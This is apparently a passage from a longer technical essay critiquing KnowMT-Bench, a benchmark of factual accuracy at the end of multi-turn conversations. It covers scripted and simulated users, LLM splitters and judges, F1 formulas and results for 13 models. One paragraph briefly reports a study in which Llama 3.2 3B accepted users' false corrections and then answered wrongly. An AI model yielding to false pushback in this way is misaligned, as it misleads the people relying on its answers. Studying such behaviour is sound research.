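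Li, Gao and colleagues tried to repair the first group automatically. A program worked out what each pronoun or phrase referred to in the original history and in the new one, and put the original name into the question if the two differed. It found invalid questions with a precision and recall of 72%. After the repair, the test's agreement with people improved slightly for most pairs of systems but was still below 70%. Using questions that people had rewritten to stand alone usually worked less well, because these were longer and introduced extra information that the systems weren't used to.

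KnowMT-Bench avoids the worst of this because its last question stands alone, but its questions can still seem abrupt. One example in the drafting instructions asks for the largest commercial bank in the United States, then whether Chase offers personal accounts, then what a customer needs to open one. If a model names a different bank in its first reply, the user still asks about Chase next. The gold answer still applies, but a real person would be unlikely to have this conversation.

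The scripted user also never reacts to an error. A real user might object to a false statement, giving the model a chance to correct it, or might believe it and build the next question on it. Objecting would probably reduce the harm from a bad history, and believing the statement would probably increase it, so it isn't clear which way the script biases the results. The replays in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* have the same limit, and Li and colleagues state that their estimates exclude any effect of users adapting.

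### Simulated users

A language model can play the user instead. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues write only the first question of each conversation. A second model then reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up, which the tested model answers. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. For legal conversations, the second model is told to write a natural question that a lawyer or law student might ask next, building on the discussion and focusing on particular cases or principles.

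Simulated follow-up questions always fit the previous reply, and they take less labour than written question lists. *One Battle After Another* criticises written lists for the labour they require and for the risk that developers tune their models to a fixed list.

However, simulated users are easier to talk to than real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulated users the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations in which a person spent at least four turns on one task. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six of the simulated users averaged between 309 and 2,102. The seventh, UserLM, averaged 90, but its developers had trained it on real users' messages, including a collection that supplied some of the conversations in the comparison.

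The simulated users also tended to volunteer more about themselves and give more positive feedback, and a grammar checker found fewer errors in the messages of five of the seven. Long, clear and friendly messages leave a chatbot less to infer, so Liu, Yun and colleagues warn that such tests may overestimate how well chatbots perform. The written questions in KnowMT-Bench are open to a similar criticism because they are grammatical and name their subject in full.

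Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people used chatbots for maths tutoring or for writing documents, and compared people's ratings of the chatbots with ratings from simulated conversations. Adding a profile of a real person's knowledge and writing habits to the simulated user's instructions raised the correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents, at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation. These correlations are for groups of conversations, such as all those between one chatbot and users with problems of a given difficulty, so they don't show that any single simulated conversation is realistic. Also, neither task resembles a series of factual questions.

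Their data also show that results vary between users. In 12 of the 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same chatbot (35.3%), only one person reached the right answer. KnowMT-Bench has one script per question, so it can't measure this variation.

The bigger difficulty in testing the last answer is that nobody knows the last question in advance, so annotators can't prepare a gold answer. Different models also end up with different last questions. The difficulty of the questions changes over the conversation too. Fan and colleagues found that errors became more common from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, but less common in coding. Their explanation for coding is that users start by asking for a whole program and end by asking for a fix to one function, which leaves less room for invented code.

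They attribute the rise in the other fields to models building on their own earlier mistakes. That may be right, but a simulated user told to be specific may also ask about more obscure details as the conversation goes on. Because question difficulty changes with turn number, error rates by turn can't separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking the same question both on its own and at the end of a dialogue. Even in KnowMT-Bench, though, each question has only one dialogue, so the two-turn and five-turn dialogues end in different questions. A fair comparison between lengths has to start from how well the model answers each set of final questions on their own.

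A benchmark could combine the two approaches by letting a simulated user write the earlier questions in response to the model, then ending every conversation with the same prepared question. The gold answer would still apply, and the earlier questions would fit the replies. But the earlier questions would differ between models, and the prepared question could seem out of place if the conversation had drifted.

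## How the last answer is scored

KnowMT-Bench uses two language models to score the last answer. The first, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, splits the answer into atomic statements, which are self-contained claims that can be checked one at a time. The second, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judges each must-have fact against the full last answer and each atomic statement against the full gold answer. Chen and colleagues compute the benchmark's main scores from these two sets of verdicts.

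Some of the tested models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues score only the final answer from these models. If a model reaches the 1,024-token limit without giving one, they score its reasoning instead. To check whether the limit was lowering these models' scores, they doubled it for one of them, QwQ-32B. Its factual F1 on questions asked alone fell from 21.3% to 20.2%.

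### Splitting and judging

The splitter receives the last question and the last answer. It is instructed to write self-contained claims that cover everything in the answer, with a separate claim for each item in a list. In one example, an answer lists nine possible causes of abdominal pain, and each cause becomes a separate claim. The example is flawed because it also lists a tenth cause, emotional stress, that isn't in the answer, and the splitter should not add anything.

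The judge can reach three verdicts on a statement. The reference text may support it (entailed), conflict with it (contradicted), or do neither (neutral). The examples in the judge's instructions show where the lines fall:

- If the text says that people with diabetes should limit sweets to once or twice a week, it contradicts the statement that they should avoid sweets.
- If the text lists some causes of a pain but leaves out appendicitis, the statement that appendicitis is a possible cause is neutral.
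- If the text recommends "lifestyle changes" for high blood pressure, it does not support the statement that patients should eat less salt, even though eating less salt is a lifestyle change.

In the last example, a reply that gives the right advice in general terms does not count as supporting a specific must-have fact, so it gets no credit for that fact.

Chen and colleagues use separate prompts to ask the judge whether a statement is supported and whether it is contradicted. A statement is neutral if the judge answers no to both. The judge could also answer yes to both, but the scoring formulas assume this never happens.

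Judging each atomic statement against the whole gold answer, and each must-have fact against the whole answer being scored, takes *m* + *n* comparisons for *m* statements and *n* facts. Comparing every statement with every fact would take *m* × *n*. With 16 statements and 4 facts, the totals are 20 and 64.

Using the whole text probably makes the verdicts better too. For example, one must-have fact about vehicle tax is that a driver needs an original MOT certificate to tax a vehicle at a Post Office in Northern Ireland. A reply might say in one sentence that special rules apply at Post Offices there, and in the next that the driver must bring the certificate. Only the two sentences together support the full fact.

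### Recall, precision and F1

Let *F* be the set of must-have facts for a question and *S* the set of atomic statements in the model's answer. *F*⁺ contains the facts that the answer supports, and *S*⁺ the statements that the gold answer supports. Vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. For one answer,

factual recall *R* = |*F*⁺| / |*F*|,

factual precision *P* = |*S*⁺| / |*S*|,

factual F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

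Factual F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low whenever either of them is low. Chen and colleagues compute it for each answer and then average over all the questions, which gives a lower figure than taking the harmonic mean of average recall and average precision. For example, when GPT-4o answers the questions alone, its average recall is 41.9% and its average precision is 32.2%. The harmonic mean of those averages is 36.4%, but its factual F1 is 29.0%.

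An invented example shows what the formula rewards. Suppose a question has four must-have facts and two models answer it.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic statements | 8 | 16 |
| Statements the gold answer supports | 3 | 4 |
| Must-have facts covered | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Factual precision | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Factual recall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Factual F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

For answer A, the F1 is 2 × 0.375 × 0.75 / (0.375 + 0.75) = 0.50. Answer B is more complete, and its other 12 statements could all be true but absent from the gold answer. The judge would then label them neutral, and they would lower precision just as false statements would. B would match A's score if it still covered all four facts with four supported statements but had only 12 statements in total.

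B arguably deserves a lower score, because the reader has to find four necessary facts among sixteen claims. But penalizing B makes factual F1 a measure of concision as well as accuracy. If a conversation makes a model wordier, its factual F1 can fall even when its answer contains every essential fact and no false claims.

Repetition can raise the score. If answer A repeated its three supported claims once, it would have 11 statements, 6 of them supported, and its F1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.63. This happens only if the splitter lists the repeats, which its instructions do not explicitly tell it to drop. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) counts repeated information only once, which brought its scores slightly closer to human scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT.

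### Contradictions

Chen and colleagues measure hallucination with the same formulas, using contradictions in place of support. *F*⁻ contains the must-have facts that the answer contradicts, and *S*⁻ the statements that the gold answer contradicts:

misrepresentation rate = |*F*⁻| / |*F*|,

false claim rate = |*S*⁻| / |*S*|.

The hallucination F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and lower is better. It is 0 when an answer has no contradictions, so answers A and B would both get a perfect score if all their unsupported statements were neutral. A false statement about something the gold answer doesn't cover is also neutral, so it isn't counted.

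The harmonic mean makes this score lenient. It is 0 if either rate is 0, so a contradiction that the judge detects in only one direction has no effect. This seems to happen often. For GPT-4o's answers to questions asked alone, the average misrepresentation rate is 7.0% and the average false claim rate is 3.5%, yet the average hallucination F1 is 2.3%. Because the harmonic mean of two numbers lies between them, its average can fall below both averages only if the two rates often differ, with the misrepresentation rate higher for some answers and the false claim rate higher for others.

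K-QA has simpler measures. Its "comprehensiveness" is the same as factual recall:

comprehensiveness = |must-have statements the answer supports| / |must-have statements|.

Its "hallucination rate" is a count instead of a share:

hallucination rate = |must-have and nice-to-have statements the answer contradicts|.

In one case, the doctors warned in their answer that taking Buspar and Zoloft together may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction. The model wrote that there were no known major interactions between the two drugs, which counts as one contradiction.

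Manes and colleagues never split the model's answer into statements, so extra claims count against it only if they contradict the doctors. K-QA would rank the invented answer B above answer A, with a comprehensiveness of 1.00 against 0.75 and no contradictions in either. It also didn't penalize Google's chatbot Bard for averaging 242 words per answer, nearly three times as many as the doctors wrote.

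A model can do well on K-QA's hallucination rate by saying little, and Manes and colleagues point out that an empty answer gets a perfect score. Refusals also lower the rate. When they gave GPT-3.5 retrieved medical documents, it declined to answer 11% of the questions, and contradictions fell from 27.9 to 17.9 per 100 questions. If the refusals contained no contradictions, the rate among the questions it did answer was about 20, so refusals account for part of the improvement but not most of it. Comprehensiveness also fell, from 56.2% to 50.5%, which is why it needs to be read together with the hallucination rate. The two F1 scores in KnowMT-Bench also need to be read together, since an empty answer would have a hallucination F1 of 0 but also a factual F1 of 0.

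### Tokens per fact

KnowMT-Bench also measures how much text a reader has to get through. If the answer is *T* tokens long,

tokens per supported fact = *T* / |*F*⁺|,

tokens per contradicted fact = *T* / |*F*⁻|.

If the invented answers A and B were 160 and 320 tokens long, A would use 53 tokens per supported fact and B would use 80. Lower is better for supported facts. For contradicted facts, Chen and colleagues treat higher as better because the errors are sparser. But padding also raises this score. A 200-token answer that contradicts one fact scores 200 tokens per contradicted fact, and padding it to 400 tokens doubles the score without removing the error.

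Neither formula gives a value when the number of facts is zero, so Chen and colleagues substitute the largest value that any other answer in the dataset produced for that measure. One long answer can therefore raise the average a great deal. Suppose a model gives three answers. The first uses 50 tokens per supported fact, the second uses 300, and the third has no supported facts. The third is also assigned 300, and the average is 217. If the second answer had been twice as long with the same number of supported facts, both it and the third would get 600, and the average would be 417.

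This matters most for contradicted facts, because most answers have none. GPT-4o's average misrepresentation rate is 7%, but an answer with the average 5.6 facts would have a rate of 18% if just one were contradicted. Most of the values in GPT-4o's average are therefore probably substitutes.

The significance tests show signs of this. For each of the 13 models, Chen and colleagues tested whether tokens per contradicted fact were higher in dialogue, comparing the two values for each question. Every p-value rounds to either 0.00 or 1.00. We would expect this if most questions had the same pair of substitute values, one for the question alone and one for the dialogue, because nearly all the differences would then have the same sign. The test would mainly compare the most extreme answer in one setting with the most extreme answer in the other. Tokens per supported fact should be less affected,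 since fewer answers have no supported facts.

### Agreement with human graders

To test the splitter, Chen and colleagues compared its output with human splits of 100 answers from four models. Some answers were to standalone questions and others came from the ends of dialogues. The number of statements differed between the splitter and the humans by an average of 18.1%, relative to the mean of the two counts. The splitter left out 5.9% of the content, ranging from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 7.5% for GPT-4o's.

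The same 100 answers yielded 1,687 pairs for the judge, each pairing a single statement or fact with the full text on the other side. Three people labelled every pair. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.62, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Chen and colleagues treated the majority label as correct and compared three possible judges against it. The F1 in the table measures how well a judge's verdicts match the human labels, and is not the factual F1 of an answer.

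| Judge | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The chosen judge, Qwen2.5-14B, had an F1 of 83.6% before rounding. It disagrees with the human majority on about one verdict in six. Each answer produces about 17 verdicts, so a typical answer has two or three that most people would reject. This makes the score of a single answer unreliable, but an average over 801 questions is much steadier as long as the errors don't mostly push scores in the same direction.

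K-QA's judge, GPT-4, did about as well. Three doctors labelled 402 statements from 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.70, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority 83.0% of the time. Manes and colleagues consider this comparable to human performance, since pairs of doctors agreed 83.2% of the time. But this comparison makes GPT-4 look better than it is, because a majority of three is more reliable than one doctor. A judge as good as a doctor should agree with the majority more often than two doctors agree with each other. In the KnowMT-Bench study, the kappa between two people was 0.60 to 0.63, while the kappa between one person and the majority was about 0.80, partly because the majority included that person's own vote.

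A judge from the Qwen family might favour Qwen's answers. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy across the four models' answers, and its accuracy was lowest on Qwen2.5-14B's own answers, at 81%. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out favouritism, because a judge can make as many mistakes on one model's answers as on another's while being too generous to one and too harsh on the other.

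Chen and colleagues report the judge's accuracy for each model, but not separately for answers given alone and answers given in dialogue. The second breakdown would be more useful, because the benchmark is meant to compare those two settings. If answers in dialogue are longer, and longer answers are harder to judge, part of the measured effect could come from the judge's errors.

### Replacing the judge or the splitter

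As a further check, Chen and colleagues rescored four models, first with GPT-4o replacing the judge and then with it replacing the splitter. Each cell shows factual F1 for the question asked alone, then for the same question at the end of a dialogue, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

| Tested model | Original scoring | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o as splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.99, 28.08 (0.91) | 38.06, 37.86 (0.20) | 29.54, 29.24 (0.30) |
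| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.33, 19.49 (4.84) | 33.82, 29.19 (4.63) | 24.51, 19.54 (4.97) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.06, 21.37 (2.69) | 32.95, 29.26 (3.69) | 24.41, 21.50 (2.91) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.30, 20.31 (3.99) | 32.37, 28.54 (3.83) | 24.47, 20.97 (3.50) |

Using GPT-4o as the judge raises every score by about 8 to 10 points. Its own scores rise by 9.1 and 9.8 points, and DeepSeek-V3's by 9.5 and 9.7, so it doesn't clearly favour its own answers. The two judges matched the human labels almost equally well, so we can't use those labels to determine which level of scores is right. A factual F1 of 29% is therefore only meaningful when compared with other scores from the same judge.

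Changing the scoring model affects the points lost in dialogue less than it affects the scores themselves. DeepSeek-V3 loses between 4.6 and 5.0 points whichever model does the scoring, and the average loss across the four models is 3.1 points with either judge. GPT-4o's loss, however, shrinks from 0.91 points to 0.20 with GPT-4o as judge and to 0.30 with GPT-4o as splitter. Its hallucination F1 gets worse in dialogue with the original scoring, rising from 2.29% to 2.47%, but improves with GPT-4o as judge (from 3.36% to 3.11%) or as splitter (from 2.55% to 2.26%).

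Chen and colleagues conclude that all four models lose factual F1 in dialogue, whichever judge model scores the answers. The table supports this, and the loss is well established for three of the models, but GPT-4o's loss is smaller than the difference that changing the judge can make.

Scores based on matching words would have shown a larger drop for GPT-4o. Its score on BLEU-4, an older measure that counts short sequences of words shared with the reference answer, is 24% lower when the question is part of a dialogue than when it is asked alone. Its factual F1 is only 3% lower in relative terms. A change in wording or length can lower BLEU-4 without changing any facts, so the two-step method, whatever its faults, is closer to what the benchmark is meant to measure.

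### Statements that need the earlier turns

One weakness of this method appears only in dialogue. The splitter and the judge receive the last question but none of the turns before it, and the last answer can refer back to those turns.

Suppose a model's second reply about vehicle tax mentions the MOT certificate, and its last answer says that a driver in Northern Ireland must show the original of "that certificate" at the Post Office, along with paper proof of insurance. The user can identify the certificate, but the splitter can't. If the splitter leaves the phrase as it is, the judge may not be able to match the statement to the gold answer, and factual precision falls. If it replaces the phrase with a specific certificate, it may wrongly choose the insurance certificate, since insurance is the only other subject in the sentence.

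Factual recall also drops, although it doesn't depend on the splitter. The judge checks the last answer for the must-have fact about the MOT certificate, but that answer doesn't contain the words "MOT certificate". The answer to a question asked alone can't refer back to earlier turns, so any points lost this way also look like harm done by the conversation.

The last question can be understood on its own, which limits the problem. It mentions Northern Ireland and vehicle tax, and the splitter receives it, so the problem only arises when the answer refers to earlier replies. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Their human check doesn't show it either, because they don't report the splitter's errors separately for answers at the end of a dialogue.

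Tests on single replies show that splitters lose context even when it is in the reply itself. For VERIFACT, Liu and colleagues had four people examine 451 statements that SAFE, an existing fact-checking system, had extracted from chatbot replies. They found that 12.68% were incomplete. Of the incomplete statements, 38% contained something ambiguous, such as an unclear name or reference, and 51% had lost a condition. In one case, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that people stopped wanting gold jewellery.

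These figures imply that about 5% of all the statements were ambiguous and about 6% lacked a condition. These shares could be higher in the last answer of a dialogue, which can refer to more earlier text.

Missing context can also change the verdict. When people completed the incomplete statements in a second, larger set, the verdict from a web-based check changed for 24.9% of them. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so the vague versions had made the replies look more accurate than they were. A vague statement such as "a certificate is required" could also be marked correct too easily against a gold answer. Unclear references could therefore raise or lower factual precision, but they are more likely to lower factual recall than to raise it.

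### Giving the splitter more context

The obvious remedy is to show the splitter the conversation. Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) did this in *WildClaims* with 3,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT. In their example, the claim "It was released in 2010" is ambiguous until an earlier message shows that "it" is the first iPad. They adapted two existing extraction methods to take in the conversation history and ran both with GPT-4.1.

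Joko and colleagues used the same model with two different methods to split 7,587 replies into claims. One method produced 31,108 claims, or 4.1 per reply, and the other 90,797, or 12.0 per reply. The number of claims is the denominator of factual precision, so the choice of method could change the score considerably. Replacing the splitter in KnowMT-Bench changed the scores little, but that test changed the model, so it doesn't show that the scores would stay stable under different splitting instructions.

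A splitter that sees earlier turns might also extract claims from them, and the last answer would then get credit or blame for something the model said before. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much information each contribution adds to a discussion, has a rule against this: the model may use the context only to work out what words such as "it" refer to, and must take claims only from the message being examined. KnowMT-Bench could adopt the same rule with little extra work.

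*Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) covers extracting statements from conversations in general. It labels each statement with its speaker, the turns it came from, and any qualification, such as "after I move". A grader could use the source turns to identify and count the statements in a last answer that depend on earlier turns.

Added context can introduce new errors. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared three splitters on the ChatGPT biographies and on 200 longer GPT-4 answers about a wide range of subjects. Two models, one of which had also done the splitting, checked whether each statement made sense alone and whether the original text supported it. Between 91% and 99% of the statements made sense alone, depending on the splitter, the texts and the checking model.

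VeriScore, the splitter that did best on that test, was less faithful to the longer answers than *TriQua*. The original text supported 96% to 97% of VeriScore's statements, compared with 98% to 99% of *TriQua*'s. In examples the researchers looked at, VeriScore sometimes added information that wasn't in the text. In a dialogue, a splitter could make the same mistake by attaching the wrong certificate to an otherwise correct statement.

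A check for whether a statement makes sense alone would miss this error, because "the driver must bring the original insurance certificate" is clear. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses a stricter definition that would catch it. A statement must be understandable in isolation and keep the meaning it had in context.

Fixing the splitter would not change factual recall, because the judge compares must-have facts with the original answer. A model could instead rewrite the last answer first, replacing "that certificate" with "the MOT certificate" and changing nothing else, and the splitter and the judge could both use the rewritten version. To measure the effect, researchers could have people check the rewrites for a sample of dialogues, then score the answers before and after rewriting. If the loss in dialogue shrank, the reduction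 would be the part caused by the scoring method.

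## The same questions asked alone and asked last

Chen and colleagues asked 13 models all 801 questions, both alone and at the end of a dialogue, with self-generated histories, the 1,024-token limit and no random sampling. Factual F1 was lower in dialogue for 12 of the 13 models, and the average fell from 23.6% to 21.9%.

The table gives results for six of the models, in percent. The first number in each cell is for the questions asked alone, and the second is for the same questions at the end of a dialogue.

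| Model | Factual recall | Factual precision | Factual F1 | Hallucination F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 21.0 → 15.8 | 24.3 → 19.5 | 3.24 → 3.45 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43.5 → 44.3 | 22.9 → 17.8 | 24.3 → 20.3 | 2.41 → 2.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.0 → 51.7 | 18.1 → 17.7 | 23.4 → 22.1 | 3.03 → 4.32 |
| GPT-4o | 41.9 → 42.6 | 32.2 → 29.2 | 29.0 → 28.1 | 2.29 → 2.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.4 → 55.4 | 24.3 → 24.1 | 28.2 → 27.9 | 2.37 → 2.36 |
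| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3 → 35.3 | 20.6 → 19.1 | 18.4 → 18.7 | 4.03 → 4.16 |

DeepSeek-V3 lost 19.9% of its factual F1 and Qwen-2.5-72B lost 16.4%, while GPT-4o lost 3.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.2%. Only Llama-3.1-8B gained, by 1.3%. Size doesn't predict the loss. The Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters lost 11.0%, 5.2%, 3.8% and 16.4%.

These uneven losses change the ranking. DeepSeek-V3 is fourth of the 13 models on questions asked alone and tenth in dialogue. Qwen-2.5-72B has the highest factual F1 in its family on questions asked alone but falls behind the 32B and 14B versions in dialogue. Someone who chose a model by its single-question scores could therefore choose badly if factual F1 measures what they want, which it may not. GPT-4o leads in both settings because it makes fewer statements that the gold answer doesn't support, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro covers 13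 to 15 points more of the must-have facts.

Chen and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the losses could be due to chance. The test takes the difference between a model's two scores on each question, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the falls with those of the rises. Nine of the 12 losses were significant at the 5% level. The exceptions were Qwen-2.5-32B (p = 0.06), GPT-4o (p = 0.08) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.33).

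These one-sided tests could detect only a fall, and Chen and colleagues report no correction for running 13 of them. Dividing the 5% threshold by 13 would leave clear losses for four models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and possibly for a fifth, QwQ-32B.

### Longer answers with about the same facts

Precision fell for all 13 models, by 3.1 points on average. Recall rose for eight models and fell for five, rising by 0.3 points on average.

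By a rough calculation, lower precision accounts for all or nearly all of the F1 loss in 11 of the 13 models. Recall accounts for more of it in the two Gemini models. For DeepSeek-V3, for example, putting the average precision and recall for questions asked alone into the F1 formula gives 29.4%. Replacing only the precision with its value in dialogue lowers this to 23.9%, and replacing the recall as well makes almost no difference. These figures are harmonic means of averages, so they are higher than the reported scores.

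Precision can fall even when a model's answer includes just as many supported facts. Suppose an answer has 19 statements and the gold answer supports 4 of them, for a precision of 21%. If the model adds six unsupported statements, precision drops to 4 in 25, or 16%. DeepSeek-V3's average precision fell by about this much while its recall stayed the same, so its answers in dialogue probably contained about a third more statements. It also used 31% more tokens per supported fact, which fits this estimate.

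Most of the unsupported statements are neutral. For DeepSeek-V3, the neutral share of statements rose from 75% to 80%, while the contradicted share rose from 3.9% to 4.0%. Across the 13 models, the neutral share rose by an average of 3.3 points and the contradicted share fell slightly. Since neutral statements can be true, a drop in factual F1 that comes from them isn't yet evidence that the model knows less, or is less truthful, at the end of a conversation.

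Chen and colleagues' figures show that recall improves for most models as a conversation goes on, and they note this in an appendix. Yet elsewhere in the same appendix, they describe the fall in factual F1 as a decline in "factual coverage" and say it shows that comprehensive recall gets harder as the conversation continues.

Some of the results still support their reading. Recall fell for both Gemini models, one of which is the newest model in the test, and the 5.3-point fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the largest change in recall in either direction. A longer answer also has more chances to include a must-have fact, so recall ought to rise with length, but DeepSeek-V3 seems to have written a third more without covering any more of the list.

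The four models with the highest recall on questions asked alone (the two Gemini models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3) all had lower recall in dialogue. Of the other nine, only Llama-3.3-70B lost recall, by 0.3 points. The penalty for not repeating earlier facts would produce this pattern because it affects thorough models most. The pattern would also appear if the conversation made thorough models forget more.

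The token limit is another possible cause, because it can cut answers short. Chen and colleagues doubled the limit for QwQ-32B only. Its loss in dialogue then grew from 2.0 points to 2.6, so the limit doesn't explain the loss for that model. They report no such check for the Gemini models, where the fall in recall matters more.

The clearest change in the experiment was in tokens per supported fact, which rose for 12 of the 13 models, significantly for 11. GPT-4o went from 226 to 255 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 from 339 to 444, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 367 to 544. Only QwQ-32B improved, from 526 to 468.

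Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rose from 674 to 697 tokens, but the test for a rise gave a p-value of 1.00, which means the question-by-question differences pointed strongly towards a fall. A few very high values must have pulled the average up, perhaps the substitutes for answers with no supported facts. For the other models, both the average and the test show a rise, so a user at the end of a conversation has to read more to get the same facts.

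### Did the models contradict the facts more often?

Hallucination F1 rose for 11 of the 13 models. The rise was significant for only three: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result to ties. Most answers score zero for hallucination both alone and in dialogue, and the test can't use tied pairs. With so few pairs left, it could easily miss a small increase, so a high p-value doesn't show that conversations are harmless.

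Their p-values don't fit their further claim that where the score changes, it consistently gets worse. Even if only five questions changed and all five got worse, the p-value would be about 0.03. It is 0.35 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so many of those models' answers must have improved.

Hallucination F1 combines two rates. The first, the share of must-have facts that the answer contradicts, rose for 12 of the 13 models, by 1.1 points on average. With 5.6 facts per question, that is roughly one more contradicted fact in every 16 answers. The second, the share of the model's own statements that the gold answer contradicts, rose for only eight models.

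The first rate is the best evidence in the experiment that conversations make answers less accurate, because it changes in the same direction for nearly every model. But Chen and colleagues report no significance test for it, and the 13 models' results aren't independent, since all the models answered the same questions and the same judge graded them all. Longer answers also give the judge more text in which to find a conflict, real or mistaken.

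The second rate is a share of statements, so it can barely change while the number of errors rises. If DeepSeek-V3 did write a third more statements in dialogue, and the contradicted share rose from 3.85% to 4.00%, then it made about 38% more contradicted statements per answer. A modest rise in contradictions is therefore plausible, though the experiment doesn't settle it.

### Models that reason before answering

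Reasoning models did not consistently outperform non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 21.6% on questions asked alone, compared with 24.3% for DeepSeek-V3. In dialogue, R1 scored slightly higher, at 19.9% compared with 19.5%. QwQ-32B scored below Qwen-2.5-32B in both settings, by 1.6 points on questions asked alone and 2.7 points in dialogue.

The test conditions put these reasoning models at a disadvantage. Their reasoning counted towards the token limit, and Chen and colleagues restricted the Gemini models to 256 tokens of reasoning. When a model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, the benchmark scores the unfinished reasoning, which is bound to contain statements missing from the gold answer. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens didn't help QwQ-32B, whose factual F1 in dialogue fell from 19.3% to 17.6%, but that is still a low limit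 for a reasoning model. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how reasoning models perform when they can use as many tokens as they normally do.

### The same question in other tests

The closest parallel to this experiment uses much simpler answers. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 factual questions, to which they could reply yes, no or "I don't know". Each question came alone and as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns took one of four forms:

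- procedural messages with no connection to the question
- messages about related topics
- similar messages built around made-up terms
- messages with made-up terms that pushed the model towards the wrong answer

Most of the effects were neutral or beneficial, but Neergaard and colleagues were worried by Qwen2.5-7B's results with the misleading messages. As these conversations got longer, the model gave fewer correct answers and fewer "I don't know" responses.

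A history of related messages made Qwen2.5-7B more accurate in the yes-or-no test, but in KnowMT-Bench the model lost 11% of its factual F1 in dialogue. The whole loss came from precision, which doesn't apply to a one-word answer. Factual recall rose from 34.3% to 36.3%, which is consistent with the yes-or-no result. This supports the view that the conversation changed the length of the model's answers more than its factual knowledge.

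We can't rely too heavily on a yes-or-no test, because a model can state different facts in a short answer than in a paragraph. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared answers to the same factual questions asked in isolation and as part of a more complex request. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it and then get it wrong in an account of his life. If a conversation caused mistakes only in longer answers, a yes-or-no test would miss them.

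The content of the conversation history can affect accuracy far more than whether there is any history. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, selected 46 questions that Llama 3.2 3B had answered correctly before accepting a false correction from the user. They then asked each question again, varying the history but keeping the final wording the same. The model got 16 right when the history included the whole argument, and 42 when it included only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. It also got 42 right in an earlier run with no history.

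The neutral history therefore did no visible harm, though it was only one exchange and the model was sure to know most of these answers. Dutta and colleagues also chose the questions because the model had given in on them, so the gap between 16 and 42 isn't an estimate for conversations in general. Users in KnowMT-Bench never push a false answer, and any false statements in its histories come from the model.

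On other tasks, the losses can be much larger. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 task switches mid-conversation and found that many significantly lowered performance on the second task. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on material from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found drops as large as 73% after a long conversation history. That figure is the worst case, so it isn't comparable to the average loss in KnowMT-Bench.

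In real conversations, the history can instead improve the last answer. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last message in each of 180 conversations between people and chatbots, with and without the earlier messages. A second model rated how well each answer met the user's request, on a scale from 0 to 4. Weighted to match the collections the conversations came from, the ratings averaged 3.80 with the full conversation and 3.31 with only the last message. Many of the last messages depended on earlier ones, which probably explains the difference.

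In 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed enough to change what the user might do. Some of those differences are probably random, since Tannenbaum generated one answer per condition and didn't measure how often two answers to the same input would differ. The difference in ratings is harder to attribute to chance.

Tests that don't repeat the same question can show larger falls. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups are different questions, so the scores don't show how much of the 16-point drop the conversation caused.

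### Newer models

All but one of the 13 models in KnowMT-Bench date from 2024 or 2025. The newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest drop of the 12 models whose factual F1 fell, compared with a 5.6% drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One newer model isn't enough to establish a trend, and later models have no published scores on this benchmark.

More recent evidence comes from other kinds of task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on coding, databases, actions and mathematics. In the baseline, each task was already spread over several turns. Adding clarifying exchanges that changed neither the task nor the correct answer lowered accuracy by a further 4.43 points on average, with a drop in all eight models.

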